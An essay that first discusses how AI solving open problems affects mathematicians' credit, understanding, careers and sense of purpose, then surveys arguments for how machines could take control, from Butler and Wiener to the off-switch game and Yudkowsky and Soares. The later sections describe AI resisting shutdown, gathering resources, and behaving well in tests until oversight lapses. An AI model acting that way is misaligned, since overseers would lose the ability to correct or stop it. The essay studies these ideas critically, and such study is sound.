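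Part of the loss is about being first. Matt Zaremsky's group had spent four years on the Boone–Higman conjecture, a question in the algebra of symmetry, making about one breakthrough a year. He compared the work to slowly uncovering a dinosaur skeleton, until a trillion-dollar company dynamited the site, handed over the bones and drove off. Mathematicians have always risked being beaten by a rival, but a rival solves one problem and usually explains the solution afterwards. Hugo Duminil-Copin, the medallist who wept at the news, wrote that he had expected a few of his problems to be solved eventually. Instead, every major open problem he had ever mentioned in public was solved overnight.

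Peter Woit, in *Slopocalypse* (2026), blames the way mathematics assigns credit. People earn it by solving problems, although a solution is only a proxy for new understanding. Woit thinks OpenAI set out to claim as much of that credit as it could. The competition has already made mathematicians more secretive. Some have stopped listing open questions at the end of their papers in case bots collect them, according to The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026).

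Other mathematicians miss the search for an answer more than the credit for finding it. Tasmin Chu, who is early in her career, wrote that she grieved less for the answer to her problem than for the years of quiet thinking she had expected to spend on it. Duminil-Copin compared an AI proof to being airdropped on the summit of Everest. Tao said that nobody can unhear a spoiler. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) describes the pleasure of staring at a blank sheet of paper and exploring the unknown with nothing but one's mind.

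But much searching is no pleasure, and whether people feel relief or loss when a machine finds the answer may depend on how their own search was going. Miek Messerschmidt, a mathematician in Johannesburg, gave Claude a problem that had stumped him, and it found the solution within 30 minutes. He told Coda Story that he was disconcerted, but also relieved that he "didn't have to go down this dead end any more".

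The loss of understanding affects everyone who uses mathematics, including people who don't care who solves a problem. Tao said of the Riemann proof that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically" from it, and compared the method to strip-mining. People have caused this kind of damage too. Early in his career William Thurston, the medallist who held that mathematics exists to advance human understanding, proved several dramatic theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. He explained his ideas much less well than he proved his theorems. Other mathematicians left the field, and research in it collapsed.

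It can also be hard to know which proof to study. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the computer-checked version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof does not match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the checked version solves the problem. OpenAI accepts that its models may have found two different proofs, so someone who studies the paper may be learning an argument that no computer has checked.

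People can still come to understand a proof after a machine has found it, though they can no longer be the first to prove the result. Within days people had cut the Riemann proof from 17 million lines to 76,000, and Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that Fields medallists were beginning to follow it. Tao may learn more from it than he expected.

Young researchers face a further problem because AI now most easily answers the kind of questions supervisors usually give new graduate students, which are hard enough to teach them something and easy enough to finish. Students can still work through these questions as exercises, as they do with theorems that Euclid proved, but exercises do not earn them a doctorate or a job. Tristan Humbert was applying for research posts when the manuscripts appeared, and spent the morning rewriting a research plan that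 had become obsolete. Chu had to rewrite a grant proposal due the following week.

In a survey from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, about 70% of 268 early-career mathematicians thought their chances of staying in the profession had fallen since mid-July, while 9% thought they had risen, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey*. Those with the most to worry about may have been the most likely to respond, and those who doubt their future in the profession may not leave it.

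The threat to careers differs from the other threats because money could fix it. If a government guaranteed Humbert a salary for life, his difficulty with the job market would be gone, but Chu's problem would remain. Alain Valette of the University of Neuchâtel already has something like that security. He has had a 46-year career, and wrote that the questions that had guided it were wiped away and that he now stood among ruins.

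### Mathematicians who see a gain

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician who works on AI at Google DeepMind, thinks the medallists' objections will become less convincing with time. In his reply, published in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he points out that mathematicians already use theorems they have never fully understood. The classification of finite simple groups, a kind of periodic table of symmetry, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Finding longitude at sea once brought fame and large rewards, and nobody mourns the skill now that satellites do the job.

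Nguyen's longitude example works well for results that people want to use. Sailors needed to know where they were, and few of them took up navigation because they enjoyed the calculation. The example works less well for a subject in which, as Jordana Cepelewicz of *Quanta Magazine* put it, people pose problems largely because they "represent interesting journeys". Nguyen also works for a company in the AI race, though that is no reason to think he is wrong.

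AI lets some people do more of the work they care about. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student, pays $200 a month for an AI tool that searches the literature and fills gaps in his proofs. He starts with an overall plan for the project and the methods he wants to use, and says he wants the machine to help him "process my own ideas faster". He no longer has to read a 500-page textbook to find out whether it is relevant. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, calls AI a fantastic tool and has used it to prove new theorems, but adds that he is speaking for himself "at this stage in my career". An established professor can use AI to get results faster without having to show a hiring committee which of them were his.

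People also enjoy finding things out, and someone who has wondered about a question for twenty years has reason to be glad of the answer wherever it comes from. An earlier batch of results, which OpenAI announced in August, included one on a problem that the computer scientist Henry Yuen had worked on for a couple of years as a student. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026), Yuen admits to a complicated mix of feelings, the first of which was "Wow". He cared deeply about the answers.

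Optimists such as Deng expect people to keep moving to the part of the work that machines cannot yet do. In a 2014 book, Jordan Ellenberg compared mathematicians to action heroes outrunning a fireball, because they reclassify whatever a computer learns to do as computation. Several mathematicians in Philadelphia said that inventing new concepts and theories would be the next work safe from machines. Tsimerman was unconvinced, because people had said the same about contest problems and then about research problems. The optimists' reassurance holds only while some work remains beyond machines, and machines advanced quickly between July and November.

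### Whether understanding was always the point

Benjamin Collas, a mathematician at Kyoto University, argues that his colleagues are anxious about the wrong loss. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), he calls theorems and proofs the "residue" of mathematics and human understanding its product. People can copy a proof, but each reader has to rebuild the understanding of it, usually with help from teachers and colleagues. Universities and funders treated theorems as the product because they could count them. Now that machines can produce theorems easily, he thinks, it has become clear that understanding is scarce.

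As evidence, he cites reports from people in the AI industry that training models on published papers and forums worked less well than the companies had hoped, so they paid mathematicians to write new explanations. If these reports are right, training the models depended on explaining mathematics, which universities barely reward.

M. Levent Doğan, who wrote the other reply on Proofs and Prompts, agrees that understanding matters more than results, but is more critical of his own profession. He argues that mathematicians built institutions that reward publication, and that it would be strange to blame machines for becoming very good at it. He also asks why anyone should assume that machines will master proofs but lag behind in everything else. Collas concedes much of this point. He wrote in August that no system yet chose which new concepts were worth defining, but that he would not bet against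 one doing so.

His main claim can still hold, because it is about people's understanding. However well a machine explains a theorem, the reader still has to understand it. But this is a better reason for people to keep learning mathematics than to keep doing research. A teenager who works through Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes gains understanding without discovering anything that wasn't known in 300 BC. If understanding is the only goal, mathematicians could pursue it by reading and never do research.

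Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto imagined a library with a proof of every theorem and excellent guides to explain them. He expected mathematicians to be "unbelievably excited" and get straight to work, asking about the Riemann hypothesis and then about their own obsessions. Giovanni Mongardi of the University of Bologna imagined colleagues reduced to priests of a "Machine-God", interpreting its pronouncements for the laity. Both describe nearly the same job, which would appeal to someone who does mathematics in order to know but repel someone who does it in order to find out for himself. Most mathematicians presumably want both, and until this year they didn't have to choose. Tao said in a lecture in Philadelphia that the different goals of mathematics used to go together, but now people may have to sacrifice one to pursue another.

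### What happened to chess and Go

Richard Borcherds, another Fields medallist, has compared mathematicians to chess players, who also had to get used to losing to machines. The comparison is worth testing because the effects on chess have had nearly thirty years to appear.

Chess has grown more popular since Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Kasparov remained the top-ranked human player until he retired in 2005. Chess.com had more than 100 million members by the end of 2022, and Gukesh Dommaraju became world champion in 2024 at 18. Children now learn from programs that could beat any grandmaster, and spectators follow games with a computer's evaluation of every move shown beside the board.

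In March 2016 Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of the East Asian board game Go, lost four games out of five to AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind. He retired in November 2019, telling the Yonhap news agency that even if he became the best player, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". In 2024 he told *The New York Times* that he had no longer been able to enjoy the game. He had also been in a long dispute with the Korean Go association, so AI may not have been his only reason for retiring.

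Most professional Go players carried on, and they improved. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Minkyu Shin and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. The quality of their decisions had hardly changed for decades, but it rose after programs overtook them, and they tried more moves that nobody had played before.

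So an activity can flourish after machines surpass everyone who does it, while a particular person loses what made it worthwhile. Lee had wanted to be the best there was, a hope that a club player who started in 2020 never had and does not miss.

### Whether research could have a human league

Chess survived largely because people agreed to keep machines out of it. Organisers search players for phones, and each game lasts a few hours in a room where officials can watch. Such a ban would be harder to enforce in research, because a project takes years and some of the thinking happens where nobody can watch. Mathematics does have human contests, such as the olympiads for school pupils, but the contestants sit in an examination hall and answer questions that somebody has already solved.

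A machine's victory at chess also doesn't stop two people from starting a new game whose outcome nobody knows. But the Boone–Higman conjecture cannot go back to being open. A group of friends could agree to avoid the solution and look for their own, and some probably will, but they would know that anyone could look up the existing one. Mathematicians may also find it harder to replace the questions they lose, because new conjectures used to come from working on old ones.

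Chess also attracts sponsors because millions of people play it well enough to enjoy watching someone play brilliantly, whereas very few can follow a paper in group theory. Governments and universities pay for research because they expect it to find things out, and for teaching because they want educated students. They are unlikely to pay thousands of people to rediscover what a machine can supply in three hours, unless the aim is to train those people or to preserve human knowledge of the subject. Even if mathematics followed the example of chess perfectly, most research mathematicians would need another job, because chess supports only a small number of professionals.

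Correspondence chess is a closer match for research, because players have days for each move and nobody can watch them. Its international federation allows them to consult computers. Nearly every game between leading players now ends in a draw, because both sides get almost flawless advice. The game still has devoted players, who look for positions that programs misjudge, but far fewer people follow it than follow chess between unaided players. Researchers who can use any tool may find, as these players did, that they have less and less to add.

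The strongest objection to the comparison comes from Kirwin Hampshire, a mathematician who wrote online that AI had brought on "a profound spiritual crisis". Colleagues told him that he could go on doing mathematics as before, however good the machines became. His complaint, according to Blaze Media's *Is this the number-crunchers' come-to-Jesus moment?* (2026), is that mathematicians would then be working without consequence, like exhibits in a museum of human accomplishments. Hampshire had believed that his theorems would add to what humanity knew, whereas chess players never expected their moves to matter outside the game.

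### What makes an achievement valuable

How much Hampshire has lost depends on what makes an achievement valuable. In *Achievement* (2015), the philosopher Gwen Bradford argues that an achievement consists of a process and a product. The process must be difficult, meaning that it takes a good deal of effort, and the person must bring about the product competently, not by luck. The value comes largely from the process, because people exercise their will and reason when they struggle with something hard, which she thinks is good in itself.

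On Bradford's account, the partial results of Zaremsky's group are still an achievement, because they took four years of effort and skill. OpenAI's work didn't make them any less difficult, just as faster cars don't make a marathon easier. The account also explains why people don't readily congratulate someone who types one request and receives a proof. OpenAI's model produced most of the October results from a single prompt. Alpöge's case is harder to judge because he wrote, in the announcement that Defector quotes, that he had discovered the Riemann proof "working with Claude". On Bradford's account, his achievement depends on how much of the difficult work he did.

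Alberto (2026) reaches a similar view less formally in *Millennium Pastimes*. He argues that difficulty is valuable because it makes people realise more of their potential and shows them where that potential lies. He says this is not worship of hardship, since he would accept a struggle only where it leads to a better life.

Putting so much weight on effort makes useless effort look too good. Suppose two women dig identical tunnels through a hill, one with an excavator and the other with a spoon, even though she has an idle excavator next to her. The second works far harder, and with great persistence and ingenuity, yet few people would admire her more. Bradford could reply that good use of reason also counts, and that digging with a spoon is a poor use of it. But then the value of the effort depends on whether there was a better way to do the job, and mathematicians now have one.

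The product seems to matter as well. A chemist who works for ten years on a vaccine and then learns that every pharmacy already stocks it has lost something, even if the work helped her develop as a person. Bradford's theory can describe this loss because she allows that a valuable product can add to the value of an achievement. It implies that machines take away only that added value. This seems right for someone who loves the struggle, but it seems to understate the loss for someone who put up with the struggle for the sake of the vaccine.

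### A life of games

The Irish philosopher John Danaher argues in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that paid work is bad for most people and that they should welcome its end. But he worries that machines could also cut the link between what people do and what happens in the world. If machines cure diseases and prove theorems, people can enjoy the results without having contributed to them.

He considers two solutions. People could merge with their machines to keep up, or they could turn to pursuits whose stakes they set themselves. He prefers the second, which he calls a virtual utopia. It would include chess, crafts and sports, and wouldn't require a virtual reality headset.

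Danaher draws on Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game in *The Grasshopper* (1978) as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Golfers, for example, could carry the ball to the hole but choose to hit it with a stick. Suits imagined a utopia in which people have everything they need and computers hold all the answers. One inhabitant still wants to be a scientist, so he does his own research without looking up the results, just as someone who likes crosswords avoids looking at the solution.

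Suits also saw the flaw in this picture. At the end of the book, his hero, the Grasshopper, fears that many people would conclude their lives had been worth nothing if they learned that their serious work had only been a game. Hampshire's reaction is very similar.

Danaher can answer that games build skill, character and friendship, and that plenty of paid work affects the world no more than games do. Both points are true, but they miss part of what people would lose. A surgeon who discovered that all her patients had been actors would feel cheated, however much she had improved, while an actor playing a surgeon would not, because he knew from the start that no one was ill.

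If that is the difference, much of the present grief may be limited to people who spent years on mathematics believing they were needed. Children who grow up with the machines would take up the subject with different expectations, as young Go players have. This is only a guess, and it would be little comfort to the 268 people in the survey. People still grow up loving chess even though machines play it better, but no generation has yet grown up with machines that are better at every serious pursuit.

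### Purpose when nothing needs doing

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom asks whether people would still have a purpose in a "solved world", where technology can do everything and society is run well enough for everyone to benefit. He calls losing one's job to machines shallow redundancy, because hobbies and self-improvement remain. In deep redundancy, these become pointless too. Nobody needs to exercise if a pill keeps them fit, or to study if a machine can put the knowledge into their brain.

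That last possibility would undermine even Collas's view that each person has to rebuild the understanding of a theorem. In a solved world, a machine could do the rebuilding while the person slept, and the only reason left to work through the proof would be wanting to do it oneself.

Bostrom thinks life could still be very good. It could be full of pleasure and rich experience, and people could do things for their own sake. They could also adopt artificial purposes, for example by setting themselves a goal and ruling out shortcuts, as people do in games. If they found it hard to care about the goal, technology could make them care.

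This last step is open to doubt. Someone who could have any desire installed could be made just as content counting blades of grass, an example the philosopher John Rawls used in a different argument. A person who cares about prime numbers because they are fascinating has a reason to study them, but someone who arranged to find them fascinating in order to have something to do seems to have got the reason backwards. Bostrom could reply that nobody chooses their first interests, and that a child who catches a love of mathematics from a good teacher has also had a desire installed. But that case differs because the teacher thought mathematics was worth loving.

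His better answer is that some purposes come from other people. If a girl wants her father to hear her play in a concert, a robot can't take his place, however well it listens. No machine can satisfy a wish for a particular person's attention or effort. Traditions are similar, since people can honour the dead only by doing it themselves. Much of mathematics is already like this. Students often want a teacher who once found the subject hard, and colleagues want somebody to work with at a blackboard.

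But this kind of purpose lasts only while other people want what a person provides. A student who prefers a patient machine to an impatient professor takes away part of the professor's purpose, and has no obligation to choose the professor instead. Bostrom's inhabitants could look for another purpose without worrying about the rent, whereas Humbert had to look for one while worrying about the rent and applying for jobs.

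## How control could pass from people to machines

Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would at some stage "take control", but he did not explain how. Other writers, at least one of them long before him, have tried to supply the steps. Most of them describe one of two routes. People could come to depend on machines so heavily that they can no longer refuse them anything, or machines could pursue aims that nobody intended and defeat every attempt to stop them. Either way people would lose control, but they would not necessarily die out. Extinction requires more:

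| Step | For people to lose control | For people to die out |
|---|---|---|
| Machines become better than people at most of what gives people control | Needed | Needed |
| People depend on machines too much to stop using them | One route | Not needed |
| Machines pursue aims that nobody intended | The other route | Needed |
| Machines improve one another faster and faster | Not needed, but leaves less time to react | Not needed, but leaves less time to react |
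| People cannot correct the machines or switch them off | Needed | Needed |
| Machines can keep running without people | Not needed | Needed, unless the machines perish too |
| What the machines do leaves no room for people | Not needed | Needed |

The table leaves out cases where someone uses obedient machines to kill everyone, because the machines would be doing what that person wanted.

### Samuel Butler's successors

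Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer in New Zealand, suggested that people were building their own evolutionary successors. The Christchurch newspaper *The Press* printed his letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, on 13 June 1863. The Dutch artist Joost Rekveld, in an essay with the same title, writes that he knows of no earlier text that makes this suggestion.

Butler compared the first lever with the machinery of the *Great Eastern*, the largest ship of the day, and noticed that machines had developed much faster than plants or animals. He thought machines went through something like natural selection, because people keep the machines that serve them best and build more like them. He predicted that man would in time become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". He thought the machines would probably treat people well, because they would need people to build, feed and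 repair them. Butler ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, and wrote that if this was impossible, it only proved that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest".

He returned to the idea in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*. A traveller finds a country that destroyed most of its machines centuries earlier, and he translates the treatise that started the upheaval. The civil war over the machines reportedly halved the population. The treatise's author fears how fast machines are changing, not any machine that already exists. He considers the objection that people will always be the masters because they scrap any machine that fails to serve them, and replies that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". Steam power has allowed the population to grow, he argues, so giving it up suddenly would be like doubling the number of mouths with no more food. Anyone who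 gives up machines while competitors keep them will lose out. There will also be no obvious moment to rebel, because most people will accept any arrangement that brings them better food and clothing more cheaply.

Another Erewhonian answers that machines are just extra limbs. A spade lengthens the arm that holds it, and a train is "a seven-leagued foot that five hundred may own at once". This is a good reply to the claim that machines are a rival form of life. A city that would die without its waterworks is not ruled by them, because pipes and pumps have no aims. But the city can no longer do without them, and its position would be much worse if they also decided who got the water. Gradual disempowerment is close to Butler's idea, but with decision-making machines instead of steam engines.

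Butler did not believe his own theory, and called it "obviously absurd" in a letter to Charles Darwin of 11 May 1872. He had worked it out "for mere fun", then put it in the novel to show how plausible "a little ingenuity and distortion" can make an absurd idea. His hidden target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which Bishop Joseph Butler defended Christianity by comparing it with the natural world. Some reviewers thought he was mocking Darwin instead, so he added a denial to the second edition and wrote to Darwin again that he had "intended no villainy by the machines".

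Butler was writing satire, so nobody should cite him as a man who studied machines and came to fear them. The satire does not refute his argument, but it gives readers reason to look for a distortion, most likely in the comparison with evolution. People select machines for usefulness, much as breeders select dogs, and dogs are more obedient than wolves. Rapid progress in steam engines also does not turn them into creatures. The passages about dependence and competition do not rely on the comparison and are still worth taking seriously.

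In the Erewhonian treatise, the writer also admits to a less respectable motive, pride. He says he would lose all self-respect if he thought anything could ever surpass his race. Turing later found the same pride behind the "Heads in the Sand" objection.

### The purpose put into the machine

Norbert Wiener disagreed with the argument by which, by 1960, many people dismissed Butler's prediction, that nothing can come out of a machine that its makers have not put in. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) pointed to a program that learned to play checkers (draughts) by adjusting how much weight it gave to different features of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener warned that people might not work out why such a machine did what it did until long after it mattered.

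He combined this with an old idea from stories, that magic grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener's own example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped making bottles. A machine trained on war games might similarly win on points at the cost of the nation's survival. If a machine acts too quickly for people to intervene, Wiener wrote, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

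To keep control of a machine, its owner must be able to stop it and know when to do so. Wiener compared the owner to a patient with ataxia, who has sound muscles but falls over because he cannot feel where his limbs are. The factory owner could have stopped production on any day of those six months, but he did not know he needed to.

Wiener also saw a contradiction in wanting machines to be both intelligent and completely obedient. Slaveholders wanted the same of their slaves, who had to be clever enough to be useful, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He supposed that many clever Greek slaves in ancient Rome had ended up directing their duller masters.

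Arthur Samuel of IBM, the programmer who lost to the checkers program, published a refutation in *Science* four months later. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote in a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions derived from these". He thought that believing otherwise meant believing in magic or denying that people have free will.

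Samuel was right that his program had no will, but Wiener's bottle factory doesn't have one either. Its mountain of unsold bottles results from a subsidiary intention, derived by strict rules from something the owner asked for. Samuel's reply is therefore more effective against Butler's idea of living machines than against Wiener's example of a machine that follows instructions literally.

Samuel also held that a machine could do nothing until someone had shown it how, so people would always have to understand more than the machine did. According to Burck's *Fortune* feature *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964), Samuel admitted one possible exception. Someone might build a machine as complex as a brain, which could act independently of people. Samuel thought this about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck estimated that copying the brain's cells and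 connections would cost more than $1 quintillion, but his figures (10 billion cells at 5 cents each, with about 100 connections apiece at 1 cent) come to about $10.5 billion.

Today's language models are much closer to Samuel's exception than to his rule. They are artificial neural networks, and training improves their answers by strengthening or weakening billions of connections. Nobody writes out the steps they follow, and their makers understand only part of how they work. Samuel expected people's control over an artificial brain to grow with their understanding of it. He may well have been right, but engineers didn't need that understanding to build one.

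In comments he drafted in 1981, Samuel granted that computers had advanced much further than Wiener expected, but still called Wiener's later fears an "almost paranoid obsession". He complained that Wiener's followers were "flaying the computer for man's failings". Wiener also worried about human failings. He told U.S. News & World Report, in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness". In a passage quoted by The Marginalian (2019), he warned that the future would not be "a comfortable hammock" with robot slaves in attendance. The two men disagreed more about whether a disaster was likely than about who would be at fault.

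Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, has a different objection to stories about literal-minded machines. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018) he asks why anyone would expect a machine to be brilliant enough to take over the world and yet too stupid to understand what people meant. Language models have strengthened his point, since they usually interpret even poorly worded requests correctly. But a machine could understand people's purposes without sharing them, just as a tax lawyer may know what Parliament intended by a law and still help clients avoid it. The risk depends on which purpose a machine's training has led it to pursue, and a machine that understands people very well could also be better at hiding any difference between its purpose and theirs.

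### The intelligence explosion

Wiener's owner had six months to notice the bottles. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing to break German codes during the war, described how people might have much less time. In a 1965 paper, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about AI, finds that Good had already described this in 1959.

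Whether there is an explosion depends on how long each round of improvement takes. Suppose the first takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The rounds then take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and so on. However many there are, they never add up to more than 24 months. In general:

total time = length of first round ÷ (1 − ratio of each round to the one before)

This works only if the ratio is below 1. With a first round of 12 months:

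| Each round takes | First ten rounds | All rounds |
|---|---|---|
| half as long as the one before | just under 24 months | 24 months |
| 10% less time than the one before | 78 months | 120 months |
| the same time | 120 months | never finish |
| 10% more time than the one before | 191 months | never finish |

If every round doubles the machine's ability, ten rounds make it 1,024 times as capable. In the first case, where the rounds get shorter, most of that increase comes in the last few weeks of the second year. If every round takes a year, there is no explosion. The same increase takes ten years, and people have a year to study each version before the next arrives.

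No real process could fit infinitely many rounds into two years, because running experiments and making computer chips takes time. If no round can take less than a month, the machine completes five rounds in the first 24 months and becomes 32 times as capable. That would still be a huge change, and progress would speed up towards the end.

Short rounds also achieve little if each one gains less than the last. Suppose the first round raises ability by 100%, the second by 50%, the third by 25% and so on. Even if all of them finish within 24 months, the machine levels off at just under five times its original ability. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has warned about AI for more than twenty years, therefore treats the explosion as a question about returns on investment, meaning how much further ability a machine gains by using its ability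 to improve itself.

There is evidence that returns on research can fall. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that continuing to double the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But the doubling continued because the industry hired more people, and an AI company could add copies of its best model much faster than a university can train engineers. The copies would still have to share the available computing power, which could become the main limit.

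Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This proviso is awkward because people would be relying on the machine's advice about controlling it before they knew whether they could trust that advice. Good began his paper by stating that the survival of man depended on building such a machine early. According to James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good wrote in 1998 that he suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction".

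People could lose control to machines, or go extinct, even without an intelligence explosion. A machine that took thirty years to surpass people could still end up in charge. But in a fast transition, people would lose the chance to make a mistake with one version and correct it in the next.

### Goals that serve other goals

Clever machines would not be dangerous if they had no reason to act against people, and Pinker argues that intelligence doesn't give them one. He defines intelligence as the ability to find ways of achieving a goal, which doesn't determine what the goal is. In his account, people associate cleverness with a wish to dominate because human intelligence evolved in competitive animals through natural selection. Engineers who design a machine need not copy that wish.

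Suppose a city gives a machine that can make long-term plans the job of keeping its streets clean. The machine can't clean anything once someone has switched it off. It could clean more with more lorries, money and electricity, and the streets would get dirtier if someone changed its goal. So even without any wish for life or power, it has reasons to stay on, gather resources and keep its goal. These are instrumental goals, which a machine pursues because they help it achieve almost any other goal.

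*The Basic AI Drives* (2008), by the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, gave the first well-known account of these drives. Omohundro argued that a system with a harmless goal may still do harm, and he described the drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His list includes improving oneself, protecting oneself and acquiring resources. Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014) and paired it with the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Pinker makes a very similar claim and finds it reassuring, because a clever machine need not want power. Bostrom worries that such a machine need not care about people and may have a use for power whatever its goal.

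The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, argued that machines could endanger people out of indifference rather than malice, by using scarce resources that people need.

It is much less clear how far this reasoning applies to real machines. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a sceptical post from a research group at Utrecht University, sums up Omohundro's view as saying that a system's goals will "always justify the means", so that even a chess program would threaten anything that stood in the way of winning. Chess programs have beaten people for decades without attacking anyone, because they evaluate only moves on the board and so cannot plan to steal electricity. The argument applies only to machines that have information about the world outside their task and can act in it.

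Some goals also give a machine little use for power. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions the goal of using as few resources as possible. A machine that has to deliver one parcel by five o'clock has less reason to seek power than one that has to keep delivering as many parcels as it can indefinitely.

Having a reason to do something doesn't always lead to doing it. Nearly everyone could use more money, and so has an instrumental reason to steal, but most people don't because they care about other things too. A machine with many aims might likewise accept being switched off because it also valued honesty or obedience. Omohundro allows for this with the word "unless". The disagreement is about how reliably developers can build such restraints into a machine, and whether the restraints would hold when breaking them would achieve a great deal.

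### Why an off switch may not be enough

Turing mentioned switching machines off as a way to keep them under control. Wiener's factory owner and Butler's Erewhonians suggest two reasons why this might fail even if the machine did nothing to prevent it. People may not realise in time that something is wrong, or they may rely on the machine so much, for example to run hospitals, payments and the electricity supply, that switching it off would itself be a disaster.

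In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell argues that a machine could resist being switched off even without an instinct for survival. He imagines a robot told to fetch coffee. If that is its only aim, it has a reason to keep people away from its off switch, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

Russell's remedy is to make machines unsure of what people want. He analysed this mathematically with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Suppose a household robot is about to throw out a box of old papers. It estimates an 80% chance that its owner will be glad, which is worth 10, and a 20% chance that the papers are precious, in which case the loss is 20. If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20, or 4. If it first gives the owner a chance to switch it off, the owner will do so only when the papers are precious,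 and the expected value is 0.8 × 10, or 8. A robot that is trying to do what its owner wants should therefore not prevent the owner from switching it off, because the owner knows something that it doesn't.

The result depends on the robot being uncertain and the owner being sensible. A robot that is sure the papers are rubbish gains nothing by waiting. If the owner makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether or not the papers are rubbish, waiting is worth 8 − 12*e*. That is less than 4 if the owner is wrong more than a third of the time, and the robot would do better to ignore the owner. Ryan Carey described a worse problem in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018). If the designers make a mistake in how the robot learns what people want, it may become confident of something false and stop listening when it most needs correction.

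Yann LeCun, a French computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks engineers can build safe aims into machines from the start. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that a drive to dominate comes from evolution and that machines will not have one unless people build it in. LeCun has since proposed machines that choose each action by checking it against built-in objectives, some of which would act as fixed guardrails. He compares making AI safe to making jet engines safe, which engineers did over decades without a general theory of safety.

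LeCun's proposal would be a real improvement on hoping that a machine picks up good aims in training, but Wiener's difficulty applies to every guardrail. A machine forbidden to injure people needs some way to measure injuries, and if it counts only the injuries its cameras detect, it can satisfy the rule by turning off the cameras. Engineers would find many such flaws by testing, as they did with jet engines, but a thinking machine, unlike a jet engine, might try to stop them from building a better one.

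### The case that everyone would die

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who now lead the Singularity Institute's successor, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that engineers will not get a second attempt. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) they argue that extinction is the default outcome if anybody builds superintelligence with methods like today's. The argument has roughly these steps:

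1. Developers grow modern AI instead of designing it. They adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well, but they do not choose its aims and cannot read them off the numbers.
2. Training a system to succeed at long and difficult tasks produces something that pursues goals persistently.
3. Those goals will be only loosely related to what its developers were rewarding.
4. A superintelligence would get the most of what it wanted by using the resources people need to live.
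5. It would win any conflict, and people could not learn from the defeat.

For the third step, Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, yet people invented contraception. It gave people a taste for sugar because sugar contained energy, yet they invented sweeteners that contain almost none. Someone who knew only what selection rewarded could not have predicted either invention. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence's wants to be at least as strange.

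The comparison is useful but far from exact. Evolution had no foresight, whereas developers can choose their examples, look for unwanted behaviour and train again. Dog breeders also work by selection and have mostly got what they wanted, but they are much cleverer than dogs. Bostrom described why it is hard to test a machine that is cleverer than its testers. The machine might behave well while it is weak, because it understands that bad behaviour would get it changed, and stop behaving well once nobody could change it. Good behaviour in tests would then be weak evidence of good aims.

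Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know how a superintelligence would win. They argue by analogy with chess, where a person can be sure that a beginner will lose to the best program without being able to predict a single move. This is true of chess, but there both players start with the same pieces and the program is known to be stronger. A superintelligence might start with no factories or weapons and have to get them from people, so its chances would depend on what people let it have or failed to protect.

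The fourth step turns lost control into extinction. Butler thought the machines would keep people alive because without people they would be "as badly off or even worse". Any machine today would depend on people to run the power stations and make the chips. That dependence would end once robots could do all of that work, and a machine could help people build the robots and wait until they were ready. So the machines' need for people delays extinction but does not rule it out.

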